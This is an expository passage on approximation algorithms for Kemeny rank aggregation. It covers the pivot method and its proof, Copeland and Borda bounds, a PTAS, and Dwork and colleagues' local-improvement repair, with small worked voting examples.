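*Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) lists guarantees for other quick methods. Copeland's ranking, which is based on the number of pairwise wins, scores at most four times the optimum, and Borda's at most five times. These are worst-case limits, so a weaker guarantee doesn't imply worse results in practice. In tests, Copeland's ranking tended to score closer to the optimum than Borda's.

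### Ranking around a pivot

Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman adapted the sorting method quicksort to this problem. Their algorithm picks a random item as the pivot, puts every item that a majority prefers to the pivot above it and the rest below, and then repeats the process on each side.

For the nine voters, choosing a as the pivot gives the ranking cab with a score of 14, choosing b gives abc with 10, and choosing c gives bca with 12. The average score is 12, which is 1.2 times the optimum of 10.

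In a tournament where every arc counts equally, the algorithm overrides, in expectation, at most three times the minimum number of majorities. It overrides a majority for u over v only if the pivot w beats u and loses to v, so that the three items form a cycle. This can happen at most once per cycle, when one of its items becomes the pivot while all three are still together. Each of the cycle's three arcs is then equally likely to be overridden.

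Let p be the probability that this happens to a given cycle. The expected number of arcs the algorithm overrides is the sum of p over all cycles. The probability that it overrides a particular arc is the sum of p/3 over the cycles through that arc, so that sum is at most 1. Every ranking must override at least one arc in each cycle, so the sum of p/3 over all cycles is at most the number of arcs that the best ranking overrides.

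Ailon, Charikar and Newman proved that the pivot ranking's expected Kemeny score is at most 2 times the optimum. Choosing the better of the pivot ranking and a submitted ballot improves this ratio to 11/7, about 1.57. The ratio falls to 4/3 when the algorithm uses the linear program's fractional values as probabilities for placing items above or below the pivot, and is again combined with a submitted ballot.

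In 2007 Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy presented a polynomial-time scheme that, for any fixed ε > 0, finds a ranking with a score of at most 1 + ε times the optimum. This is compatible with NP-hardness because the running time grows extremely fast as ε shrinks. Scores are whole numbers, so using the scheme to find an exact optimum of 1,000 would require an ε below 0.001. Betzler and colleagues describe the scheme as impractical.

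### A good score with the wrong winner

A ranking's score counts its disagreements with the voters over all pairs of items, but only m − 1 of the pairs among m items involve the item in first place. Suppose 101 voters rank 20 items. All of them put a and b in the top two places, 51 with a first and 50 with b first. On the other 18 items, 60 voters submit one order and 41 submit its reverse. The best ranking puts a first and scores 6,323. Swapping a and b raises the score by less than 0.02%, to 6,324, but makes b the winner even though a is the Condorcet winner.

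A ranking can score close to the optimum without being a Kemeny ranking, as Phung and Hamel's 2026 experiments show. One of their methods solves blocks of up to 16 items exactly and orders larger blocks at random. On random profiles with 50 items and 20 voters, it found a Kemeny ranking in all 100 trials. With five voters, it found one in 26 of 100 trials, although its scores averaged only 1.5% above the optimum.

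### Dwork and colleagues' local improvement

Dwork and colleagues proposed a repair that works on any starting ranking. It goes through the ranking from top to bottom and moves each item up one place at a time for as long as a majority prefers it to the item directly above. Each move lowers the score by the majority's margin, and there are at most m(m − 1)/2 moves.

The footrule method gives cba. Moving b above c turns this into bca, and then moving a above c but not above b gives bac, the Kemeny ranking.

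The final ranking is locally Kemeny optimal, meaning that swapping two neighbours never lowers its score. When an item stops moving, no majority prefers it to the item above, and a majority prefers it to each item it has passed. A later item may land between two neighbours, but the same reasoning applies to that item and its new neighbours.

Local optimality is enough to put a Condorcet winner first. More generally, if every member of a group beats every outsider by majority, the whole group ranks above the outsiders. The earlier proof of this used only swaps of neighbours, so it also applies to locally optimal rankings. Dwork and colleagues wanted this property to keep spam out of combined search results. A spam page that one or two search engines rank highly ends up below all the good pages if, for each good page, most engines rank the spam page lower.

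The repair doesn't guarantee a score close to the optimum, and in the nine-voter example it leaves cab unchanged, with a score of 14. But since it never raises the score, a ranking from the footrule or the pivot method keeps its guarantee after the repair. Phung and Hamel's 2026 version cuts a ranking into short segments, finds the best order within each, and repeats this with the cuts shifted by half a segment. With segments of three items, it turns cab into abc.
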